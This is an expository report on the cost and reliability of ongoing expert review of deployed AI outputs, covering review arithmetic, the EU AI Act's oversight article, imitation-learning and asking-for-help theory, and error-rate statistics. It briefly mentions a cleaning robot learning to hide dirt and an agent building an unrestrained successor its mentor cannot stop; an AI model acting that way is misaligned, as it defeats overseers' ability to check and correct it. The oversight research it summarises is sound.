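# Ongoing Expert Review of Deployed AI Outputs and the Limit Its Cost Sets on Reliability

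## What ongoing expert review is and what it costs

In ongoing expert review, qualified people check a deployed AI system's outputs for as long as the system runs. For example, nurses check the insurance requests that one system prepares, and engineers approve the repairs that another proposes for a failing server. Organisations rely on this review because AI systems make mistakes that only someone who knows the field will notice, and because new kinds of cases keep arriving after launch. Review takes hours of skilled work, and those hours determine how many errors are worth finding.

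*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) gives the example of a payroll payment on an invented bank statement. The debit column shows the amount as "(480,000.00)" rupees, with the parentheses serving as a minus sign. If a system reads every digit correctly but loses the sign, it turns the payment into a receipt and makes the balance 960,000 rupees too high. Lonkar's design shows the reviewer a crop of the page, the exact characters, the signed value the system derived from them, the column, the running balance, the model's confidence and the result of an automatic consistency check. The reviewer can use these to tell a misread character from a misunderstood parenthesis or an amount in the wrong column, and can then confirm the entry, correct it or refer it to someone else.

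Reviewers can make mistakes too. Lonkar wants operators to count separately the machine errors that reviewers correct, the machine errors they accept, the correct outputs they needlessly change, and the ambiguous cases they refer onward. Saying only that "a human checks it" does not distinguish these outcomes. The quantities below make them measurable.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| r | review share | fraction of outputs that a human reviews |
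| p | true error rate | fraction of outputs that are wrong, whether or not anyone notices |
| s | catch rate | fraction of wrong outputs that a reviewer who sees them flags |
| a | false-alarm rate | fraction of correct outputs that a reviewer flags by mistake |
| f | flagged-error rate | fraction of reviewed outputs that reviewers mark as wrong |
| c | cost per review | what one review costs |
| L | loss per error | the harm, in money terms, of one error that gets through |

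An operator can read r and f directly from the logs. The true error rate, p, is harder to measure, because f leaves out the errors that reviewers miss and includes their false alarms. Estimating p from f therefore requires a statistical correction. The catch rate is also hard to measure, because nobody has a list of the errors that reviewers missed. One way to measure it is to plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real outputs and count how many of them reviewers flag.

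### Who sees what, and when

In review before release, a person approves an output before it takes effect. In review after release, the person checks it afterward and can only undo or repair its effects. Reviewing before release protects better but makes everyone wait, though the wait is often tolerable. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people who build AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks of several steps. Of those with a deployed agent, 66% could accept response times of minutes or longer. One team interviewed for the paper has its agent recommend actions during server incidents, and engineers decide whether to execute them.

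Experts can review every output or only a sample. Reviewing a random sample costs less and shows how common errors are across all outputs, but it leaves most errors uncorrected. With escalation, the AI system passes a case to a human when a rule requires it or when the system itself flags the case. This focuses the same amount of review time on the outputs most likely to be wrong, but it misses mistakes the system makes with high confidence, because they never trigger escalation.

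Some operators therefore combine the two. Pan and colleagues describe teams in which a second language model scores its confidence in each response, and experts review the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) counts human workload in payment screening the same way, adding the cases that the rules send to people to the audits of automated decisions and counting any overlap once.

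### Why testing before launch is not enough

A test before launch measures p on the cases the testers thought to include. The measured p may not hold in a novel situation, which is an input or circumstance unlike those the system was trained and tested on. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave the example of an imaginary cleaning robot that learns its strategies in an office and then works on a factory floor, where some of them are dangerous. They worried most about silent bad decisions, where the robot keeps working without reporting a fault and so the case isn't escalated.

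The system may also change after launch. One team interviewed by Pan and colleagues had to keep older models running beside newer ones because a model upgrade can break an agent's workflow. Even an excellent launch test may therefore not apply to the system now in use.

Many teams have no such test. Fifteen of the 20 that Pan and colleagues interviewed worked without a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers, and seven relied on expert review while they built test sets from scratch. In insurance work, teams learn late whether an output was right, through a financial loss or a delayed approval for a patient. Software is easier to check, since a program either compiles and passes its tests or does not. Even there, Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a reviewer with a short list of changes and a row of passed tests may not be able to tell whether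 the tests covered the behaviour that mattered.

### The basic arithmetic

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs a week and 5% of them are wrong. Reviewers look at a random half, catch 80% of the errors they see, and fix what they catch. Of the 500 errors, 250 come before a reviewer and 200 of those get corrected, which leaves 300, or 3% of all outputs. In general the error rate that remains is

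p(1 − rs).

Reviewing every output (r = 1) lowers the remaining error rate only to 1% in this example, because reviewers miss a fifth of the errors in the outputs they check. Adding reviewers who do the same job at the same catch rate cannot lower it further. A second review of each output would help only to the extent that the second reviewer misses different errors from the first.

Now the cost. A review turns up an error with probability ps, so it takes 1/(ps) reviews on average to catch one, and the cost per error caught is

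c/(ps).

Suppose each review costs $20 (c = $20) and reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the outputs they check (s = 0.8). At an error rate of 5%, they review an average of 25 outputs for each error they catch, at a cost of $500. At an error rate of 0.1%, they review 1,250, and each caught error costs $25,000. The cost rises because the system has improved and errors are rarer, even though the reviewers work just as quickly and carefully.

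Whether $25,000 is too much depends on what the error would have done. A review prevents an expected loss of psL and costs c, so it pays only while

p > c/(sL).

With L = $1,000, the threshold error rate is 2.5%. At that rate, an unreviewed output has an expected loss of $25. A reviewed output also costs $25, with $20 for the review and $5 in expected losses from errors the reviewer misses. Below 2.5%, an operator who considers only money skips the review and lets the errors through.

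Cost limits reliability in this way, so improving the model can make the service less reliable if the operator stops reviewing outputs as a result. A system with an error rate of 5% and full review ends up at 1%. A better system, with an error rate of 2.4%, falls under the threshold, gets no review and stays at 2.4%. The operator's cost falls from $30 to $24 per output, but the public sees more than twice as many errors.

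The error rate above which review is worth its cost falls as the loss from each error rises. If an error costs $100, review is worthwhile only above an error rate of 25%, which only a very poor system would have. If an error costs $100,000, the threshold is 0.025%, or one error in 4,000 outputs. An operator deciding whether to review therefore needs an estimate of the loss per error, L, at least as much as an estimate of the error rate, p, and the estimate of L is often less precise. An operator that counts only its own losses will stop reviewing too early whenever customers or patients bear the rest.

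The rule can also be applied to only some of the outputs. A system might have an overall error rate of 1%, too low for general review to pay at L = $1,000, while the least confident tenth of its outputs is wrong 8% of the time. Reviewing only that tenth pays, at about $313 per error caught, and lowers the overall error rate to 0.36%. But if the confidence scores do not track the errors, the selected tenth is wrong 1% of the time like the rest, and the review loses money.

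Two of the works already mentioned lead to the same rule from different starting points. Lonkar sends an output to a person when the probability that it is correct falls below 1 − h − c/L, where h is the chance that an error remains after human review. If h is p(1 − s), the condition becomes p > c/(sL). *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* compares partial automation with review of every transaction. Partial automation saves reviews and blocks some fraud that a human would have missed, but it also approves some fraud that a human would have caught and annoys honest customers by blocking their payments. Without the terms for blocked payments, the break-even cost of a review is again psL. Because a machine sometimes catches what people miss, reviewing everything is not necessarily the safest baseline.

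The simple formulas omit false alarms, which take time to resolve and may lead a reviewer to replace a right answer with a wrong one. They also hold the catch rate and the cost per review constant. The catch rate can fall through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The cost per review can change too. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a future in which computing power drives down the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result rises because feedback takes longer to arrive and experts become scarcer. Verification can then be technically possible but too expensive to be worthwhile. In that model, deployment goes ahead without verification, and hidden risks accumulate.

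The most problematic assumption is that the operator knows the error rate p. Suppose it is 1% and the operator, following the formula, ends all review. Some months later, a new type of case makes up a tenth of the traffic, and the system gets 30% of those cases wrong. The overall error rate is now 3.9%, well above the 2.5% threshold. Review would pay again, but the reviewers who might have noticed the change are no longer there. Reviewing a small random sample helps the operator measure the error rate, and c/(sL) does not include the value of that measurement. This is a reason to keep sampling even when each review, taken alone, loses money.

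### How common the practice is

The best available count comes from Pan and colleagues, who interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025, then narrowed the survey to 86 systems in production or pilot use. They report that 74% of deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation. That figure is based on only 31 respondents, since every question was optional, and 23 of them chose human checking. Respondents could choose several methods, and 52% also named evaluation by another language model.

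The figure includes checks by end users and operators as well as domain experts, and checks during development as well as in service. It counts systems, not the share of each system's outputs that a person sees. The respondents probably come disproportionately from the researchers' own professional networks, and Pan and colleagues offer the results more as qualitative evidence than as fixed estimates of prevalence. The figure therefore doesn't show that experts review three-quarters of all deployed AI. But the survey also found that 68% of the agents take at most ten steps before a human intervenes, which also suggests that human checking is common.

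As the formulas would predict, interviewed teams that cannot review everything often try to reduce L instead. Six of them restrict their agents to read-only access, so that a wrong diagnosis of a server fault produces a bad report instead of breaking the server. Others release first to their own employees, where a mistake does less harm and someone nearby can correct it.

### What European law requires

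Operators of some systems will not be able to base decisions about review on cost alone. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. The European Commission's consolidated text requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and override an output or halt the system. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Exceptions apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where this requirement is disproportionate under the law.

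The article doesn't specify what share of outputs must be reviewed or what share of errors reviewers must catch. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", which leaves room for sampling and escalation where the stakes are modest.

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were originally due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed that date. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law. Systems on the market before those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems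 intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

### From control rooms to "scalable oversight"

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes chemical plants and flight decks where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the machine and take over when it failed. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a motivated person can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Skills also fade without use, so the operator may be out of practice in an emergency, when the plant needs more skill than usual. Simulator training only partly helps, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training the human. In the terms used here, c can rise as p falls. The World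 Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece from July 2026, applies the point about fading skills to a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and gradually gets worse at noticing what a draft has left out. On this view, a law such as Article 14 can guarantee that someone is able to intervene, but not that the person can still tell when to.

Amodei and colleagues gave the cost problem its present name, "scalable oversight", in 2016. They meant the problem of getting safe behaviour from a system when the true test of its work is too expensive to apply often. In their example, a cleaning robot's real objective might be how satisfied the owner would be after hours of detailed inspection. Nobody can inspect for hours after every training run, so the robot learns from cheaper signals such as visible dirt, and may learn to hide the dirt. They proposed using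 limited oversight more efficiently, for instance by letting the system request an evaluation when it would learn most from one. This resembles escalation, although they had training in mind and not the daily output of a finished product. A later survey, *AI Alignment* (2023), attributed the problem both to the cost of frequent human evaluation and, separately, to behaviour too complex for people to evaluate at all.

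Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, write that researchers framed the problem with the second difficulty in mind, output beyond human comprehension. They argue that the first difficulty, volume, will arrive sooner, because the amount of AI output can overwhelm reviewers long before any single piece is too hard for an expert to follow. They knew of no literature on how to scale human oversight to such volumes.

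## Theory: how expert corrections keep a system right in novel situations

An expert's correction repairs one output. If the operator also retrains the system on that correction, the system learns what to do in a situation its training didn't cover. Most of the theory on learning from corrections comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert. This theory covers how much correction a system needs, under what assumptions, and whether the need ever tapers off.

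### Why a system trained once drifts

A system can learn to steer a car from recordings of a good driver. The driver stays near the middle of the lane, so nearly every recorded moment shows the car there. The system copies the driver well but imperfectly, and at some point it steers a little too far to the right. The car is now closer to the edge than it ever was in the recordings. The system has no example of how to steer back, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes the car even further from anything the driver demonstrated.

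Ordinary statistical learning assumes that a system's inputs don't depend on its earlier actions, but they do when the system acts step by step. For a language-model agent, the situation at each step (its "state") includes all its earlier reasoning, tool calls and replies. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) points out that such an agent can therefore drift through its own history as well as through changes in the software it is editing.

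Suppose a system runs for T steps and has an error rate of e per step on the states the expert visited. If each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, the system's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most eT². Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) take this bound from earlier work by two of them in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The bound grows with T² because the system could make its first mistake at any of the T steps, with probability of about e at each, and as many as T steps may go wrong afterward.

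With e = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is at most 100 wrong steps, which is every step in the run. In a simple model where the first mistake ruins every later step, 63% of runs contain a mistake and the average run has about 37 wrong steps. If the system instead recovered from each mistake and kept its 1% error rate everywhere, the average run would have eT = 1 wrong step. Doubling the length of the run raises the average to about 114 wrong steps without recovery and to 2 with it.

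### DAgger: labelling the states the system reaches

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", to reduce the quadratic figure to the linear one.

1. The expert performs the task, and a first version of the system learns to copy the expert.
2. The system performs the task itself, and the operator records the states it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action he or she would have taken there.
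4. The operator adds the new labels to all the earlier data and trains a new version on the whole set.
5. The operator repeats steps 2 to 4, then keeps the version that does best in validation.

In the car example, the second round of data includes moments near the edge of the lane, each with the driver's advice on how to steer back. Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game, with a human expert, and on *Super Mario Bros.*, with a near-optimal planning program as the expert. The method outperformed earlier ones on both games.

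The proof compares two runs. In one, the system acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes the task. In the other, the system acts for one more step before the expert takes over. The runs can differ in cost only if the system disagrees with the expert at that extra step. This happens with probability e, and the difference is then at most u. Adding up these differences over all T steps bounds the system's extra cost, relative to the expert's, by euT. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps of any mistake, u is a small constant and the bound grows like eT. If a mistake can ruin everything that follows, u is as large as T and the bound is eT² again.

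Comparing eT² with eT slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because e is the error rate on the expert's states in the first formula and on the states the system reaches in the second, which may be harder. A system too simple to learn both normal driving and recovery will have a higher e in the second formula.

Reviewing a deployed system resembles steps 2 and 3, since experts see the cases the system met. But when reviewers correct every output before release, their corrections also keep the work on the expert's path, so the records contain few of the states the system would have reached alone. An operator who stops review because of those records may be removing what kept the system in familiar states. DAgger avoids this by giving the expert control for a shrinking share of the time, so that later data come from the system acting by itself.

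It also needs many labels. With one run per round, the number of rounds in the proven guarantee grows with the square of uT. For u = 1 and T = 100, that means 10,000 rounds of 100 labels, or a million labels, before constant factors. Ross and colleagues thought a finer analysis might reduce the number of rounds to roughly proportional to T.

Recent work on language-model agents replaces the human expert with a model. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained small models to fix software, with a larger model taking some of the turns and labelling all of them. Their model with 8 billion parameters solved 29.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, which was 3.6 points more than the next-best training method they tested. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* describes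 a cheaper variant, in which the expert model takes over at a random turn and finishes the job. This resembles escalation, but it loses DAgger's guarantee because the states after the takeover result from the expert's actions. Both results support the idea that corrections on the learner's own states help more than further demonstrations, but neither shows that people could supply corrections as fast as the expert models did.

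### What the extra labels are worth

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) make the strongest challenge to the contrast between eT² and eT in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, where behaviour cloning means training once on expert examples. They point out that the quadratic result applies to a particular way of training and does not rule out better ones. If training penalises the system more when it gave the expert's action a lower probability, the number of demonstrations needed can grow only linearly with T. In that setting, querying the expert during the system's own runs brings no general improvement, even in forgiving environments. In a simulated walking task, the trained system's shortfall did not grow with the length of the run.

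The result assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same state, that the system can represent the expert's behaviour exactly, and that one rule covers all time steps. When the expert's choices vary at random, quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable. Foster and colleagues also expect that interactive correction does help in practice, for reasons that current theory describes too coarsely. For novel situations, a more important assumption is that the demonstrations come from the same environment where the system will work. If a new kind of case appears after launch, the old demonstrations don't cover it, however the operator trained the system on them.

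In physical control, errors can grow faster than quadratically with the length of the run. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions are continuous, as with a steering angle, the learner's error when acting on its own can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run, even when both the expert and the learner are simple.

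*Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) replies to Foster and colleagues by measuring cost in individual labelled states instead of whole demonstrations, which is closer to how an operator pays for review. If labelling one state on request costs C times as much as one step of an ordinary demonstration, the paper's guarantee for interactive labelling is better when C is well below R/u, where R is the most a whole run can be worth and u is again the cost of recovering from a mistake. For a run worth 100 points in which any mistake loses at most 5, interactive labels can cost nearly 20 times as much and still have the better guarantee. If one mistake can lose all 100 points, the ratio is 1 and the advantage disappears. On several of the four simulated robot tasks tested, each 1,000 steps long, interactive labelling matched or beat behaviour cloning with half as many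 labels.

### Low-stakes alignment

Everything so far depends on mistakes being recoverable. *Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) starts from that condition in a general argument about AI safety. It defines a situation as low-stakes if people don't care much about any small number of decisions, only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The system may do badly when its inputs change, but retraining on the new cases corrects it before the losses add up, so nobody needs to anticipate the hard cases.

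Christiano scores each decision by how things would turn out if the system made it and then behaved ideally from then on, so the total loss is the sum of the losses from individual decisions. Let ρ be the largest loss one decision can cause and k the number of decisions made before retraining catches up. The aim is for the total loss, relative to an ideal system, to grow no faster than ρk√T.

Suppose a bad decision costs at most $1, retraining lags by 100 decisions, and the constant factor is 1. Over a million decisions, the bound is $100,000, or 10 cents per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it is $1 million, or one cent per decision. The average loss goes to zero even though the total keeps growing.

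The argument works only if the overseer's judgements are right. Christiano first assumes a perfect measure of each decision's value, then admits that nobody can compute one, because the facts that show whether a decision was good may not be known for years. He settles for a system that does as well as an ideal one according to the best available estimates. A reviewer who consistently misses a type of error will train the system to keep making it, and more retraining does not help.

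The argument also assumes that training works as the mathematics requires. The √T bound holds for convex problems, in which the error surface has a single valley, so training cannot get stuck in a worse one. Training a neural network is not a convex problem. Christiano answers that the system should be compared with the best one that training could find, and that the experiments he knew of in 2021 broadly agreed with the theory. It is reasonable to expect the bound to hold for neural networks on that comparison, but no one has proved it.

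The overseer must also supply enough judgements. A result in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) can be used to calculate the effect of reviewing only some outputs. If a learner with feedback on every step has a total shortfall of order √T over T steps, one with feedback on a random share r of the steps has a shortfall of order √T/√r. Reviewing a random 1% of outputs therefore takes a hundredth of the labour and makes the bound ten times as large, which is a very good trade when stakes are low.

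Finally, the harm has to be visible. Christiano warns that even if every big change takes thousands of small steps, things can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand". Low stakes per decision give an overseer time to react, but that time doesn't help if the overseer can't tell that anything is wrong. One reader later argued in reply to the post that existing techniques have mostly solved the low-stakes problem, but granted that a formal proof is unlikely.

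### When one error is irreversible

If a single decision can cost $10 million, the formula still holds, but with k = 100 and a million decisions the bound is $1 trillion, which is too high to justify running the system. Retraining changes only later decisions, so it can't undo a first bad decision that destroys the plant or kills the patient.

An average also hides this kind of harm. One crash in a million trips hardly changes a car's average performance, yet no amount of good driving afterwards makes up for it. Avoiding catastrophe means surviving every step, so the chance of avoiding it is the product of the chances of surviving each step. A system that is 99.99% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps.

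Such a system also cannot learn safely by trying things out. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The system's experience gives it no way to tell which is which. If it tries neither, it may miss the good outcome, and if it tries either, it may be stuck with the bad one. It therefore needs someone who already knows which action is better to tell it.

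### Asking a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a system that can ask a mentor for help. At each step, the system receives an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The system never observes that probability and learns only from the mentor's answers. The goal is for its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's while the share of steps on which it asks falls to zero.

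They first prove that this is impossible in general. Their proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections, where knowing the right action in one section doesn't help predict the right action in the next. A system that asks the mentor on a vanishing share of steps leaves most sections unexplored and has to guess there. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but over enough steps catastrophe becomes nearly certain, even though the mentor would always have avoided it.

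The positive result therefore assumes that the mentor follows a fixed policy, a rule that assigns an action to each input, and that this policy belongs to a known family simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. It also assumes that advice carries over between similar inputs, so that using the mentor's answer for a nearby input adds a risk at most proportional to the distance between the two. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization.

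Their algorithm keeps a weighted set of candidate policies and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor. It asks the mentor questions at random, to find out which candidate is right, and also whenever the current input is too far from every earlier question whose answer was the action it now proposes. The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the distance check keeps each remaining mistake small. In the theorem, most of the questions are random. The teams described earlier, who reviewed low-confidence outputs and a random sample of the rest, arrived at a similar pair of rules through practice.

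The number of questions grows like T to the power (4n+1)/(4n+2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe an input. The gap between the system's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's shrinks roughly like T to the power −1/(2n+1). As T grows, both this gap and the share of steps with a question approach zero, as one would want, but the share falls slowly when n is large because the exponent for the questions is very close to 1. The later paper by Plaut and colleagues lowers that exponent to (2n+1)/(2n+2). The table gives the share of steps with a question over a million steps, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors.

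| Dimensions of the input (n) | 2024 bound | 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |
| 100 | 97% | 93% |

These are worst-case guarantees, and a real system might need expert help far less often. But an insurance request or a patient's record has many more than ten relevant features. With that many, the theorems guarantee that the system will eventually need less help, but almost nothing about how much expert time it will save within any realistic period.

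The 2025 paper also covers a harder problem. In the 2024 model, the system and the mentor face the same sequence of inputs. In the 2025 model, the system's actions determine which situations it faces next, it is not reset after a mistake, and it must earn reward as well as avoid disaster. The proof splits the system's shortfall into the harm from reaching worse situations than the mentor would have and the harm from acting worse in them. It then shows that a method that avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense keeps both small. Plaut and colleagues describe the bounds as "only barely sublinear" in high dimensions and the algorithm as not ready for practical use. Their system starts with no prior knowledge, and they expect that starting from existing expert examples would substantially reduce the number of questions.

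### Pessimistic agents

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that asks for help without measuring distances between inputs. The agent assigns probabilities to many world-models, each a possible account of how the environment works. If its pessimism is set to 95%, it takes the most probable models until their probabilities add up to 95%, then chooses the plan whose worst-case reward across those models is highest. It defers to a mentor when every plan's worst case is zero reward, or when the mentor seems likely to do sufficiently better.

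Pessimism makes the agent wary of anything unprecedented. Suppose a valve has never opened under full pressure. One world-model is identical to the true one except that all reward ends forever once this happens. Past observations cannot rule out this model, because the event has never occurred. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it keeps the model in the set it considers, and causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore chooses something else or lets the mentor decide. Designers don't need to list the disasters or even define "bad". The agent is guaranteed, with a probability that approaches 1 as pessimism increases, never to be the first to cause a given event, provided the event is simple enough for the agent's models to detect.

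The agent also comes to perform at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter could not say how fast it falls. The decline might take a thousand years, so the result doesn't help an operator plan how many experts to employ. The full agent also requires far too much computation except with very simple models.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that needs a mentor less often over time. The agent treats large negative rewards as possible, although the true rewards never drop below zero. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore estimates that an untried scheme could bring a large loss and little gain. A mentor takes over when the agent's expected future reward falls below a fixed threshold. Mentors also take over at random, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from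 strategies it would not have tried. Over T steps, these random demonstrations take up on the order of T^(2/3) log T steps. The expected number of takeovers triggered by the threshold stays within a fixed limit, however long the agent runs.

If the agent looks about 100 steps ahead (a discount factor of 0.99), random demonstrations under the proof's schedule still take up about 70% of steps around the millionth step and about a quarter around the billionth. Nearly all of the mentor's time goes into these demonstrations rather than rescues.

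Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that no computer can run the exact agent. The agent also cannot tell good novelty from bad, so it gives up improvements that no mentor would have stumbled on. It might also build a successor without the same restraint, and a mentor who takes over the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

### Whether the system knows when to ask

All these guarantees depend on the system detecting when a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues' method requires exact distances between situations, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Researchers do not know how to build such a detector. Distance also depends on how the system represents its inputs. In Plaut and colleagues' example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray look almost identical. If the cancer risk jumped at 3 mm, a good representation would have to place them far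 apart. A system without that representation would apply the answer for one spot to the other without requesting an expert's answer.

A different line of research, "learning to defer", trains a system to hand a case to a human when the human is more likely to get it right. According to Ebtekar and Cohen, these methods compare learned success rates for the model and the expert. Lonkar's threshold for financial documents is a similar rule that also includes the cost of review. This works well for hard but familiar cases, such as blurred scans, because past cases show who does better on them. In a novel situation, neither success rate is based on relevant cases. The system may assign itself a high chance of success because the case resembles easy ones in the features it has learned to use. Learning to defer therefore saves expert time on familiar kinds of difficulty without ensuring that novel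 cases are handled correctly.

If experts are too expensive, a system can abstain on unfamiliar inputs, which avoids harmful mistakes but leaves those cases unhandled. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) analyses a system that can abstain and has a baseline policy that works on familiar inputs. Such a system can learn safely when inputs come from a fixed distribution, with results that depend on how often very unfamiliar inputs occur. When every input is far from the familiar ones, the system has no safe way to explore and cannot learn to do well.

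### Mistaken experts and a changing world

The guarantees are relative to the mentor, so a system that matches a careless mentor is also careless. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no almost-always-safe mentor exists for it. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) reports simulations of learners advised by bad experts. When the expert's mistakes were random, the learner in the worst case gained nothing from the advice. When a rarely correct expert gave answers that would be best in some other world, the learner did worse than with no advice, because the errors formed a consistent but false picture. Experts who share a misconception are closer to the second case.

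In the theorems the mentor chooses the action, whereas an expert reviewing a deployed system usually decides whether to allow an action the system has proposed. Cohen and Hutter note that a mentor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even one the mentor would never have taken. The controlled experiments discussed later show that expert reviewers do miss errors. The guarantees therefore fit escalation, where the expert takes over the case and does the work, better than approval of finished outputs.

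Changes in the world affect how many questions the system asks. In the 2024 bound, the part due to unfamiliar inputs grows with the greatest distance between any two inputs, raised to the power of the number of input dimensions. In ten dimensions, doubling that distance multiplies this part by 1,024. If new kinds of cases keep increasing the distance fast enough, the bound no longer guarantees that questions will taper off. Cohen and Hutter's agent can in principle handle change, since its world-models can include environments whose rules shift over time. But it has to learn how they shift, and the theory sets no limit on how long that takes.

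A change can also leave the inputs looking the same. If an insurer alters its coverage rules overnight, the next day's requests will still resemble earlier ones, so the distance check will find nothing unfamiliar and the system will apply the old answers. The random questions would reveal the change, because the mentor would begin to disagree with every candidate policy that had done well so far. By then the theorem's guarantee would no longer hold, because it assumes that the mentor's policy is fixed. This is another reason to keep the small random sample described earlier, even if the system rarely asks questions on its own.

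## Statistics: reading the flagged-error rate as a warning

A small random sample gives the operator a new flagged-error rate, f, every week. A rise in f can be the first sign that the system is receiving cases it can't handle. But f also depends on how well the reviewers work, and it varies by chance from week to week. The operator has to allow for both before acting on a rise.

### From flagged errors to true errors

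Of all reviewed outputs, a fraction ps is wrong and flagged, and a fraction (1 − p)a is correct but flagged by mistake. Adding the two gives

f = ps + (1 − p)a.

The right-hand side equals a + p(s − a), so the true error rate is

p = (f − a)/(s − a).

Suppose reviewers flag 7% of all outputs, including 80% of the wrong ones and 3% of the correct ones. Then the error rate is p = 0.04/0.77, or about 5.2%. Out of 10,000 reviewed outputs, about 520 are wrong. Reviewers flag 416 of those and 284 correct ones, so about two flags in five are false alarms.

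The estimated true error rate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, a. A flagged rate of 7% implies a true error rate of 7.6% if a is 1%, but only 2.7% if a is 5%. False alarms distort the flagged rate more as the system improves. With a true error rate of 0.1%, reviewers in this example flag 3.08% of outputs, and nearly all the flags are false alarms. If the true error rate then doubles, the flagged rate rises only to 3.15%, a change operators would be unlikely to notice. Operators of reliable systems therefore need a second person to check each flag before counting it. This adds little work, because flags are few, and it brings the false-alarm rate close to zero.

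*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example in which an automated checker reads 100 clinical notes, five of them unsafe. The checker misses all five and flags five safe notes instead. Every flag is wrong, but the checker still agrees with clinicians on 90 of the 100 notes, and its flagged-error rate of 5% matches the true error rate.

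The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compared an AI system with radiologists' reports on 650 scans and found at least one discrepancy in 84% of them. A second radiologist reviewed the discrepant scans and agreed with the original report in all but two. Only 52% of the 650 scans had a discrepancy over a nodule that called for action, and the other disagreements concerned findings that would not have changed the patient's care category. A hospital could report either 84% or 52% as its disagreement rate.

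### How many reviews a claim needs

Reviewers may find no errors in a sample even when the system makes some. If the error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n randomly chosen outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the highest error rate compatible with an error-free sample at 95% confidence.

If 250 reviews find no errors, the operator can claim only that fewer than 1.2% of outputs are wrong. The first stage of a Utah prescription pilot, discussed later, is this size. To claim that fewer than 1 in 10,000 outputs are wrong, the operator needs about 30,000 reviews with no errors. These cost $600,000 at $20 each and take more than a year at 500 a week. By then the model or its cases may have changed, and the earliest reviews may no longer apply to the system in use.

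Those figures assume that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only a fraction s of errors, the bound becomes 3/(ns). At s = 0.8, 250 clean reviews support only "below 1.5%", and the stronger claim needs 37,500 reviews. Finding one error in the sample raises the number of reviews needed by more than half.

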